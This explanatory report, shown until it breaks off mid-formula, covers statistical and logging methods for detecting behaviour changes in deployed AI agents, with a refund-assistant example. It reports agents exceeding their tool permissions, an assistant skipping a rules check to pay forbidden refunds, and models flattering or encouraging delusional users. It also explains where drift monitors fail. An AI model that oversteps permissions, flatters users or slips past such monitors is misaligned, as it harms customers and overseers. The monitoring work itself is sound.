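# Detecting changes in the behaviour of deployed AI agents as they happen

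## What an AI agent consists of, and what it means for its behaviour to drift

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, files or code execution. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process documents. An agent and its surroundings usually change after release. The company that trained the model updates it, engineers rewrite the instructions, notes from earlier work accumulate, and the websites and databases the agent uses change. Any of these changes can alter how the agent handles a familiar task, and a periodic audit may not find the difference until months later. Detecting it as it happens means finding it within minutes, hours or days.

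### The parts of a running agent

An online shop might use an AI agent as its customer-service assistant. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund, the assistant looks up the order, checks the shop's refund rules, and either pays the refund or passes the case to an employee. Three parties are involved. The provider trains the language model and runs it behind an endpoint, an address where other software sends text and gets text back. The deployer, here the shop, builds the assistant on top of that endpoint. The user, here the customer, writes to the assistant.

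Engineers call the software around the model the harness, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four things every harness must contain. A loop cycles through reasoning, acting and observing the result. A tool interface lets the model read and change things outside itself, such as the order database. Context management selects the text the model receives at each step. Control mechanisms are limits and checks that hold whether or not the model follows its instructions. In the shop, for example, ordinary code might block every refund above 200 euros.

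*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop in detail. The harness first builds a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, from separate modules that cover the agent's identity, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the environment, behavioural rules and skills. It then assembles the conversation so far, calls the model and checks whether the output is a final answer or a request for a tool. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and repeats the loop. If the text has grown past a set threshold, the harness shortens it before the next round, a step called context compaction. Because the model receives rules, memory and tool descriptions as one body of text, an edit to any of them can change what the agent does even if the model is unchanged.

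The model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update the weights without changing the model's name. An update made to improve one task can also alter behaviour on very different tasks. He cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model further on insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Similarly, an update meant to improve programming could make the shop's assistant grant refunds more readily.

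Serving software runs those weights on the provider's processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model's responses can change with the number of requests processed together and with the number and version of the graphics processors. The effect is largest in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because a small rounding difference in the first few words can lead to a different line of argument.

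The harness also includes settings, such as how long the model reasons. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers showed almost no sign of the harmful training until that share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share rose. Kaplan induced this change on purpose, in a model far smaller than commercial ones, so the effect may not be the same size in those models. Even so, a company that reduces reasoning to save money could expose behaviour that never appeared in its tests.

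Stored memory is harder to locate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides it into the text currently before the model, a working scratchpad and a long-term database. In deployed systems, it may be in retrieval indices, saved files, session managers or the rules for selecting context, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Suppose the assistant stores a note that a manager once approved a late refund for a kettle. Three months later, the harness retrieves the note when a customer requests a late refund for a toaster, and the assistant pays it. Outside tools can also change without any action by the shop or the provider. For example, a courier might reword its tracking page, and the assistant might then take "handed over" to mean "delivered". Users change as well, for instance when they learn from each other which phrasing gets a refund.

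The three parties see very different portions of all this.

| What changes | Provider | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Sees the change directly | Sees a notice, if there is one, and altered answers | Sees altered answers |
| Serving software | Sees the change directly | Sees altered answers or speed | Sees altered answers or speed |
| Harness | Sees only the text and settings that reach the endpoint | Sees the change directly | Sees altered answers |
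| Stored memory | Sees only the notes sent to the model | Sees the change if it keeps old versions | Sees it only where the product displays memory |
| Outside tools | Sees only the results sent to the model | Sees calls and results, if it records them | Rarely sees anything |
| Users | Sees requests from many deployers | Sees requests to its own agent | Sees only their own requests |

None of the parties in the table's columns can directly see everything listed in its rows. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites earlier work that makes the same complaint, that developers, hosts and providers each hold only partial information. A business that buys a finished agent sees even less. If one company supplies both the model and the harness, as Anthropic does with its programming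 agent Claude Code, the buyer knows little more about either than the user in the last column.

### What counts as drift

Behavioural drift is a sudden or gradual change in how an agent handles the same kind of task, measured against a stated baseline of recorded behaviour. Let B_t(y | x) be the probability that the agent does y when it receives task x at time t. The agent has drifted if B_t(y | x) differs from the baseline, B_0(y | x), for the tasks in question. Drift includes improvements as well as failures.

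A shift in the incoming tasks can change an agent's measured behaviour even when the agent itself has not changed. Suppose a retailer's assistant passes 5% of delivery questions and 40% of refund disputes to an employee. If nine requests in ten concern delivery and the rest are refund disputes, it passes on 8.5% of all requests (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%). If a bad batch of kettles then raises disputes to three in ten, the figure becomes 15.5% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%). The overall rate has nearly doubled, although the assistant treats each kind of request exactly as before. A deployer who watches only the overall rate will wrongly suspect a fault in the agent.

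Ordinary random variation can also make an agent's output differ from one run to the next. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one using those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but the text can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that sending one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an unchanged model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

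The texts differed because the server was also handling other people's requests. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which varies with load. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though in a separate speed test the fixed version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Customers of most providers cannot choose the slower, repeatable version. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. It is therefore greatest where no token is clearly the most likely, which may well be the case when an agent decides on a borderline refund.

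An alarm that compares texts word for word would therefore go off constantly. The terminology can be confusing, because *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this run-to-run variation "baseline behavioural drift" and reserves "behavioural drift" for change over time. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any observed difference is noise, and a real change has to exceed it. In earlier work that he cites, Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how often a single version of a model gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If two versions disagree on 5% of such questions, that is weak evidence of a change on its own.

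Finally, drift can be confused with a fault that was present from the first day. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents exceed their permissions while using tools. Among tasks where an agent did so at least once, it did so in roughly 83–86% of repeated runs, and the overall rate hardly changed from one round of runs to the next. This is a serious defect, but it is so stable that a monitor comparing this month with last month would not detect it. The choice of baseline can cause the same problem. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), whose results come from simulation rather than deployed systems, uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, so any fault already present in them is treated as normal.

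### Why "concept drift" fits only in part

Older machine learning has well-established terms for how models become outdated. A spam filter, for example, learns from past mail which features go with which label, and its makers then leave it unchanged. Covariate shift occurs when the mix of incoming mail changes but the right label for each message stays the same. If the link between features and label changes, because spammers have learned to write like banks, the change is called concept drift. Standard detectors raise an alarm when the filter's error rate passes a threshold, or compare the older and newer parts of a sliding window of data.

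Concept drift in the old sense can still affect an agent. When the courier rewords its tracking page, or the shop shortens its refund period, the right action changes and an unaltered agent becomes wrong. But the old sense describes a fixed model in a changing world, whereas an agent's weights, instructions and memory can all change when the world has not. Rao and colleagues quote Naihin and colleagues' point that both the agent and its environment are subject to change.

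Error rates are also hard to measure because, as Rath notes, there is often no correct answer to compare an agent's work with. A spam filter's owner, by contrast, learns fairly soon that a message was spam. The deployer can get around both difficulties by sending the agent the same reference input every day, with the same tool results. Any lasting change in the pattern of answers must then come from the agent.

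### Three time scales

Change between versions happens all at once, when an endpoint starts serving a different model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran conversations in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared the results from early October 2025 with those of an earlier benchmark from mid-August. The model behind the ChatGPT-5 endpoint in August showed about ten times more harmful behaviours, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, than helpful ones. In October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar margin through the same endpoint. The comparison rests on 14 opening prompts and on grading by a model. However, the ChatGPT-4o endpoint gave roughly equal results on both dates, so a change in the test itself is a less likely explanation. The ChatGPT-5 endpoint's name ended in "latest",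 which gave developers some warning that the model could change, but not of when it would.

For a step like this, "real time" can mean minutes or hours after the switch, because the full difference is there at once.

Change over weeks of use comes from accumulating memory, small edits to instructions and gradual changes in tools and users. Rath distinguishes semantic drift (outputs move away from the original intent), coordination drift (several agents work together less well) and, in a narrower sense than the one above, behavioural drift (new strategies that nobody intended). When change is this slow, no day looks different from the day before, so an alarm has to collect enough runs to distinguish a trend from noise. Detection in real time therefore takes days at best, and the statistical requirements determine how many.

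Change within one session has to be measured on a different timescale. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines the onset of drift as the step d such that the agent's actions before d match some faithful way of doing the task, but no faithful way can account for its actions from d onward. After the onset, the agent may return to the task by accident and leave it again, so one correct step is little evidence that it has recovered. The paper also singles out irreversible operations, which are writes the agent cannot undo. In the shop, an alarm is in time if it comes before the assistant sends the money, which may leave a few seconds. Because this definition compares the agent with an ideal course rather than with its own past, it also counts an agent that has departed from the task at step nine in every run since launch.

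Averages over a session can hide this kind of change. In the ordinary chat interface, Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often overall. But ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth of twenty turns and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent towards the end. A baseline for long sessions therefore has to record when a behaviour occurs as well as how often.

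### Audit and monitoring

In a quarterly audit, auditors pick some runs or tests, compare them with a standard, question the staff and report what they find. Continuous monitoring uses software to measure every run, or a steady share of them, and alert someone when the figures leave their usual range. If audits begin every 90 days and a change is equally likely on any day, the next audit begins an average of 45 days after the change.

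That delay matters for some things and hardly at all for others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes matching the interval between reviews to the speed of change. Governance, safety culture and incident response would get a deep review once or twice a year, and each training run, release or incident would trigger its own review. Endpoint behaviour, configuration, drift and usage patterns would need continuous automated monitoring. A certificate would list the model version and safety settings it depends on, and would lapse or go under review if they changed materially. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

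*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that monitoring finds problems as they arise and spares staff repeated requests for logs, but it requires infrastructure, upkeep and skills that audit teams often lack. Human inspectors can also be present continuously. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites US nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors, and the largest US banks, where supervisors stay on site. Inspectors who work beside a company for years may lose their independence, so the paper suggests that colleagues from outside review their findings.

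Audits and monitoring cannot replace each other. An audit can catch an agent that has overstepped its permissions ever since launch, because auditors compare its behaviour with a rule. A monitor that compares the agent with its own past will miss that problem, but it can catch a new change on the day it happens, provided that someone chose to record the relevant behaviour. People must still judge whether the change is a problem. For example, an alarm can show that refunds have risen, but someone has to decide whether they should have. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues were unsure what the plan was once an anomaly had been found.

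Even if the shop in the example records every run of its assistant, it may not know that the provider replaced the model overnight, and the provider may not know how the replacement affected refunds. Which features of an agent's architecture make such a change visible, to which party, and how soon?

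## How quickly a change can be detected: the statistics

An agent that hasn't changed still makes occasional mistakes, so a monitor needs many runs to distinguish a change from random variation. Statisticians worked out how to calculate the number of runs needed long before language models existed.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the shop's assistant pays a refund that the rules forbid in 2% of runs, and after a model update it does so in 4%. Suppose also that someone checks every run. The standard detector is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. It gives each run a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

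L = ln(probability of the result if the rate is 4% / probability of the result if the rate is 2%)

A run with a forbidden refund scores ln(0.04/0.02) = +0.693. A run without one scores ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.021. The survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, gives the running total as

W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + L_n), with W_0 = 0,

and the detector raises an alarm as soon as W reaches a threshold b.

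About 34 clean runs offset what one forbidden refund adds to the total. While the rate of forbidden refunds is 2%, the total loses 0.006 per run on average and stays near zero. At 4%, it gains 0.008 per run on average. Without the reset at zero, the total would become very negative over months of good behaviour, and after a change it would have to recover all of that before it could reach b.

Raising b reduces false alarms but delays detection. Xie and colleagues simulate a stream of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation, a change too small to see in a plot. With b = 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. With b = 1, it would come sooner, but the same stream triggers a false alarm at observation 112.

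### The delay formula

The false-alarm interval, γ, is the average number of runs between alarms when nothing has changed. The delay also depends on how different the agent's behaviour is before and after the change, and the usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. In words, D is the average score L of a run after the change, or how strongly one typical run favours "changed" over "unchanged". For an action that either happens or does not, with rate p0 before and p1 after,

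D = p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, for very long false-alarm intervals, no detector has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first optimality result for the problem. The delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation in which each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and a detector with false-alarm interval γ must collect ln(γ) units before it raises an alarm.

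For the shop, D = 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079. If the shop accepts one false alarm per 10,000 runs, ln(10,000) = 9.21, and the delay is 9.21/0.0079, or about 1,160 runs. Over those runs, the changed assistant pays about 46 forbidden refunds, while the old one would have paid about 23.

| Change in the unwanted action | Runs needed | At 1,000 runs a day | At 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
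| 2% to 4%, one signal | about 1,160 | just over a day | over three weeks |
| 2% to 10%, one signal | about 110 | under three hours | about two days |
| 2% to 4%, one of 100 signals | about 1,740 | under two days | five weeks |

A rise to 10% is much faster to detect because D is 0.084, more than ten times as large. The last row applies when the shop watches 100 kinds of unwanted action and still wants only one false alarm per 10,000 runs overall. Each signal must then average a million runs between false alarms, but this raises ln(γ) only from 9.21 to 13.8.

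After a change, the average wait for the next quarterly audit is 45 days. The monitor detects the change almost forty times faster at 1,000 runs a day and about twice as fast at 50, but it is no faster below about 26. Once the audit begins, the auditor must still detect the change. If they read 200 runs, they should expect four forbidden refunds from the old assistant and eight from the new one, but the old one would produce eight or more about one time in twenty.

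These delays are first-order approximations, which become accurate only when the false-alarm interval is very long. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives CUSUM's false-alarm interval only as a constant times e^b, and that constant is large when the rates are this close together. With b = 9.21, the unchanged assistant would cause a false alarm about once in two million runs, far less often than the shop's target of once in 10,000. With b lowered to about 4, the shop would meet that target and detect the doubling after around 400 runs, or around 1,000 with 100 signals. The table is therefore a cautious guide for planning, and a deployer should set the actual threshold by simulation.

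Richer signals shorten the delay far more than adjusting the threshold ever could. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* describes each token of a model's output with 33 numbers and estimates D at about 3.5 per token, over 400 times the shop's figure. At that rate, a detector gathers ln(10,000) units of evidence in about three tokens. The estimate is probably too high because it treats the 33 numbers as independent. Even so, a yes-or-no record of a rare action is clearly among the slowest signals a deployer could choose.

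### Why repeated significance tests fail

If a team skips CUSUM and runs an ordinary significance test on the latest data every day, as many would, it will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. At the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is one in twenty for a single test on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Each further test raises the chance of at least one false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use simulated coin flips to show how repeated checking causes false alarms. The probability of heads never changed, so every alarm was false. When they checked a standard bound once, it kept to its 10% error rate. When they recomputed it as the data arrived, the share of simulated streams with a false alarm soon passed 10% and kept growing. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks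 (a Bonferroni correction) keeps the false alarm rate within the limit, but it makes the tests less sensitive than they need to be because it ignores how much data successive tests share.

The effect is just as large with language models. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies products in which one language model, the judge, scores another's output. Li ran a rolling test at the 5% level, which the paper describes as standard industry practice, on streams where nothing had changed. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. In streams that did contain a change, 16 of 60 alarms in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second came before the change.

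### Tests that allow constant checking

Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate however often someone looks at the results. The usual explanation is a gambler who starts with one euro and, before each run, bets that the assistant's rate of forbidden refunds has doubled from 2% to 4%. A forbidden refund multiplies the money by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98. If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. Statisticians call a record of wealth with this property an e-process. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. An alarm set at 20 euros therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the rate is still 2%.

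A single gambler who starts at launch is slow to detect late changes. After 10,000 unchanged runs, the gambler's money has typically shrunk to about e^(−63) of its starting value, and it would take more than 8,000 changed runs to recover. Following Lorden, Podkopaev and Ramdas start a new gambler at every observation and raise an alarm when any gambler's money reaches 1/δ. The false-alarm interval is then at least 1/δ. CUSUM is a special case, since its running total is the logarithm of the richest gambler's money. The newer methods also let gamblers use earlier runs to choose their bets, provided each bet comes before the result, so nobody has to know the new rate in advance.

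Conformal martingales apply the same idea to data that are not yes-or-no outcomes. The monitor ranks how unusual each new observation is among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the gambler bets against this. *WATCH* (2025) describes how this controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In an example from *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), raising the alarm when wealth reaches 100 keeps that chance to at most 1%. This guarantee is easy to lose in practice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares all new data with a single frozen reference set. It acknowledges having no proof for that case and reports only low false-alarm rates in its trials.

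Conformal martingales also react to harmless changes, which is Podkopaev and Ramdas's main objection to them. Their own method tracks the error rate. It computes an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and a continuously updated lower bound on the current rate, and raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. They tested it on a handwritten-digit classifier, using images distorted in several ways. Shifting the digit was the only distortion that consistently pushed errors past the tolerance, although it looked like the mildest to the human eye.

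Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied a betting test to whole models in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They sent the same prompts to an original and a current version, scored both answers for toxicity, and trained a small neural network to place the bets. To make the altered versions, they trained small open models further until their safety training was removed. The test detected almost 80% of the changes within 2,000 samples even for the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, and larger changes took hundreds of samples to detect. False alarms stayed below 5%. As in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, the user can set a tolerance for small differences.

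Both of these methods require someone to choose the measure beforehand. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the stream, proposes yes-or-no questions about what may have changed, and bets on the answers. In tests, 30 baseline examples were enough to control false alarms. The researchers tried the method at the University of California, San Francisco, on clinical notes that an AI system had drafted and doctors had edited, from the 60 days on either side of a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update sooner than those with a fixed measure. The proposed questions also showed that after the update, doctors less often had to restructure a draft or delete irrelevant material. The trial covered one department and one update whose date the researchers already knew, so it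 tested speed of detection more than performance in real surveillance.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) trained a monitor only on successful agent runs and used CUSUM to add up how surprising each step was. It reports AUC, which measures how well the monitor separates failed runs from healthy ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A monitor calibrated on one model (Qwen 2.5 7B) and applied to another (Llama 3.1 8B) scored 0.527 and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, it scored 0.885. If a provider replaces the model, the deployer may therefore get a burst of alarms that signals the change but doesn't help identify which runs are failing until the deployer has collected a new baseline.

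### The attribution problem

A valid alarm on live traffic still leaves its cause open. Let p_t(x) be the share of task x among the requests at time t, and B_t(y | x) the probability that the agent responds with action y, as before. The overall rate of the action is

R_t(y) = Σ p_t(x) × B_t(y | x), summed over all tasks x.

An alarm shows that R has changed, but a change in either factor can cause this. At the retailer, for example, a bad batch of kettles nearly doubled the share of cases passed to employees. Collecting more runs makes the estimate of R more precise but does not show which factor changed. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists prompts, the model, retrieval sources, tools, user feedback and refusal policies among the things that can change in a deployed system. In the hospital study, a change in the edits could have come from the software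 or from doctors checking its drafts less carefully.

Reference inputs, such as 50 invented refund requests sent unchanged every day, hold p fixed, so only a change in B can change R. Requests sent through the whole harness test everything together, while those sent straight to the endpoint test only the model and its serving software. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) needs only a single output token for an endpoint test. But the endpoint test may have little to do with refunds. *You've Changed* (2025) acknowledges that its fixed prompts can detect a change in the underlying model but cannot determine why an application behaves differently. Reference inputs also don't cover kinds of request that nobody thought to include.

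Grouping live runs by task type keeps the real requests and removes most of the effect of a changing mix. It can also detect a change much sooner. Suppose the shop has ten equally common task types, and the forbidden action doubles from 2% to 4% in only one of them. The overall rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, and by the formula CUSUM needs about 93,000 runs to detect it, or three months at 1,000 a day. Within the affected group it needs 1,160 runs, which arrive in twelve days. Similarly, in Li's experiments a pooled monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a monitor with a separate test for each topic did. The mix can still change inside a group, for instance if disputes about late kettles replace disputes about broken ones.

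A simultaneous comparison gives randomly chosen users the new version while the rest keep the old one. Both versions then receive the same mix of tasks on the same days, so a difference between them must come from whatever the shop changed. Companies do this in a canary release, in which only a small share of users get the new version at first. The small share slows detection. With 10% of 1,000 daily runs, the new version gets only 100 runs a day, and detecting a doubling of the rate from 2% to 4% would take nearly twelve days, even with the old rate well established. The comparison also misses anything that affects both versions, such as the courier's reworded tracking page. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the shop has no old version to compare with the new one.

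If a language model scores the runs, a change in that judge can also change the scores. To detect this, Li keeps 200 reference items with fixed human scores, and the current judge rescores one of them after every five live items. When he replaced the judge with a more lenient model, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset, after a median of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 on the other. A stricter judge prompt also lowered the live scores, as a worse product would, but the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. This depended on checking the judge often enough. With 50 reference items and one check per twenty live items, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

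### Where agents break the assumptions

The basic formula assumes that the deployer knows the rates before and after the change. In practice, the deployer has to estimate the rate before the change. If the shop finds 20 forbidden refunds in 1,000 baseline runs, the true rate could easily be 2.9% rather than the observed 2%. At 2.9%, a CUSUM set to distinguish 2% from 4% no longer drifts downwards, so it will soon raise a false alarm.

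A wrong guess about the new rate can instead delay detection. A CUSUM set for a rise to 10% drifts upwards only if the true rate is above about 5%. If the rate has gone from 2% to 4%, the total still tends to fall after the change, and an alarm requires a chance cluster of refunds. *Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that the delay in such cases grows as a power of the false-alarm interval instead of its logarithm, so each reduction in false alarms adds far more delay. Adaptive betting largely avoids this error, but it still needs a sound baseline.

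The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Xie argues that this is hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops. In the shop, one misleading note in memory might cause five forbidden refunds in a row. With b = 9.21, three such groups close together would set off the alarm, which would otherwise take at least fourteen separate mistakes. *Sequential change-point detection* reports that the formula still holds under some dependence, provided that the average score per run settles to a constant. That average may never settle if the agent's memory keeps growing.

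Sometimes there is no stable period to use as a baseline. In the long conversations that *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines, quality began to decline at the first turn. Even in a version of the test without that decline, CUSUM rules tuned on GPT-4o mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

Finally, the example assumed that someone recognises every forbidden refund at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the correct labels to arrive late, but the delay adds to the time before an alarm. If the shop learns of forbidden refunds only when it closes its books at the end of the month, no detector can raise the alarm before then. Checking only some of the runs also slows detection, because only checked runs count towards the 1,160. If staff read 5% of 1,000 runs a day, the doubling takes over three weeks to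 detect.

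## What an agent system must record for a change to be visible: design guidance

A statistical test can only use data that someone has recorded. If the shop records only a daily count of refunds, it may notice after some days that the count has risen, but it cannot tell that an engineer lowered the assistant's reasoning setting on Tuesday afternoon. If it records the setting with every run, a short database query shows the change that evening.

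Advice on what to record comes mainly from engineers and security agencies, and hardly anyone has tested it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing provider, publishes best practices for companies that run agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the fields in software logs so that one company's tools can read another's records. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on adopting agents carefully.

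### Version identifiers

The simplest thing to record is a version identifier for each component that can alter behaviour: the model, the instructions, the reasoning setting, the tool definitions, the memory and the harness code. The harness writes these identifiers into the record of every run. For text such as the instructions, the identifier can be a hash, a short string calculated from the text so that changing even one character changes the string. A hash is more reliable than a version number typed by hand, because an engineer may edit the instructions and forget to update the number.

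With recorded identifiers, an operator can look up whether something was edited instead of inferring it statistically from behaviour. The shop would need about 1,160 runs to detect a doubling of forbidden refunds, but a new hash is visible on the first run that carries it. The hash does not show whether the edit mattered, because correcting a spelling mistake changes it just as deleting the refund limit does.

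AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* lists common causes of unplanned changes: a manual tweak in one environment, a safety setting altered during an incident, an experiment nobody reverted. It recommends keeping prompts, safety settings and tool permissions in a versioned store, requiring approval for production changes, and logging who made each one. To catch settings that have diverged over months, it also recommends using software to compare snapshots of the development, staging and production environments on a schedule and alert staff to any difference that no approved change explains. Elsewhere, AWS says that teams commonly collect user feedback and quality scores without linking them to a prompt or configuration version, so they cannot tell which edit lowered the scores.

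OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supplies standard names for part of this. In April 2026, its table for agent runs had fields for the agent's version, the model requested, the model that answered and settings such as temperature. It had none for the reasoning setting, the memory version or the harness code, so deployers have to add their own. Fields for the full instructions and tool definitions are optional, because instructions may contain sensitive information and tool definitions can be very long, but recording hashes instead avoids both problems.

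Both the requested model and the model that answered are worth recording. In OpenTelemetry's examples, a harness requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". If a later response carries a different suffix, the provider has pointed the general name at a new version. But if the provider updates the weights without changing either name, both fields stay the same, and no identifier the deployer holds reveals the change.

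### Traces

A trace is the ordered record of what happened in a run. OpenTelemetry builds it from spans, which are timed records of single operations. The span for the whole run contains a span for each model call, tool call and database search. The newer conventions also cover planning and memory operations (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

Here is an invented top-level record for one run of the shop's assistant. Names that start with "gen_ai" come from OpenTelemetry, and the shop added the rest.

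```json
{
  "time": "2026-09-15T14:02:11Z",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "invoke_agent",
  "gen_ai.agent.name": "refund-assistant",
  "gen_ai.agent.version": "4.2.0",
  "gen_ai.conversation.id": "conv_81207",
  "gen_ai.request.model": "model-x",
  "gen_ai.response.model": "model-x-0301",
  "gen_ai.request.temperature": 1.0,
  "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens": 212,
  "shop.reasoning_setting": "low",
  "shop.instructions_hash": "9f3a1c",
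  "shop.tool_definitions_hash": "b07e52",
  "shop.memory_version": "2026-09-15.1",
  "shop.harness_commit": "e41d90",
  "shop.task_type": "refund_broken_item",
  "shop.tool_calls": ["find_order", "pay_refund"],
  "shop.forbidden_refund": 1
}
```

The assistant looked up the order and paid without calling the tool that checks the refund rules. If the shop stores these records as rows in a database table, with shorter column names, one query lists every configuration that has been in use since the start of the month:

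```sql
SELECT response_model, reasoning_setting, instructions_hash,
       MIN(time) AS first_seen,
       COUNT(*) AS runs,
       AVG(forbidden_refund) AS forbidden_share
FROM runs
WHERE time >= '2026-09-01'
GROUP BY response_model, reasoning_setting, instructions_hash
ORDER BY first_seen;
```

At midnight on 15 September, the query might return this:

| Model that answered | Reasoning | Instructions | First seen | Runs | Forbidden refunds |
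|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| model-x-0301 | high | 9f3a1c | 1 September, 00:04 | 14,600 | 2.0% |
| model-x-0301 | low | 9f3a1c | 15 September, 14:02 | 400 | 4.3% |

The second row gives the minute at which the setting changed and shows 17 forbidden refunds in 400 runs, where the old rate would have produced about eight. Without the reasoning setting in the record, the query would return a single row with a rate of 2.1%, which would not stand out. The query only compares runs before and after the change, so a bad batch of kettles that arrived the same afternoon could explain part of the difference. Adding the task type to the query would help rule that out.

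Traces can also reveal a change in procedure before it affects any outcome the shop measures. An assistant that stops checking the rules will still handle most requests correctly, because most customers who ask for a refund are entitled to one. But the share of refund runs that include a rules check would fall at once. Traces can also record the number of reasoning tokens, which version 1.41 of the conventions added, according to the database company Greptime (2026). A sudden fall in that number could mean the provider has shortened the model's reasoning, even if the deployer hasn't changed its own setting.

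The conventions are unstable. Version 1.37 replaced the field for the provider's name, and later versions added fields for tool definitions, evaluation scores and retrieval. In June 2026 the project moved all the generative-AI conventions into a separate repository. Wang, who writes for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that on 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Upgrading a logging library may therefore rename a field, and a chart that depends on the old name will drop to zero. Recording the version of the conventions in each trace prevents someone from mistaking this drop for a change in the agent.

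Recording full text makes a trace far more useful for finding causes, but storing it costs money and exposes customers' data. OpenTelemetry leaves it off by default. Removing names does not fully protect users, because timestamps and details of an agent's activities can help an outsider identify its user, as Chan and colleagues warn (cited by Rao and colleagues).

A trace can show no errors even though information was lost between two steps. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes pipelines that drop, shorten or misroute information while every component reports success. To catch this, engineers need to record both what one component sent and what the next received at each handover. If context compaction removes a customer's remark that a kettle was a gift, only a comparison of the text before and after compaction will show the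 loss.

The same paper proposes a measure of how strongly each message shapes what comes next:

ε = I(A; S′ | S) / H(S′ | S)

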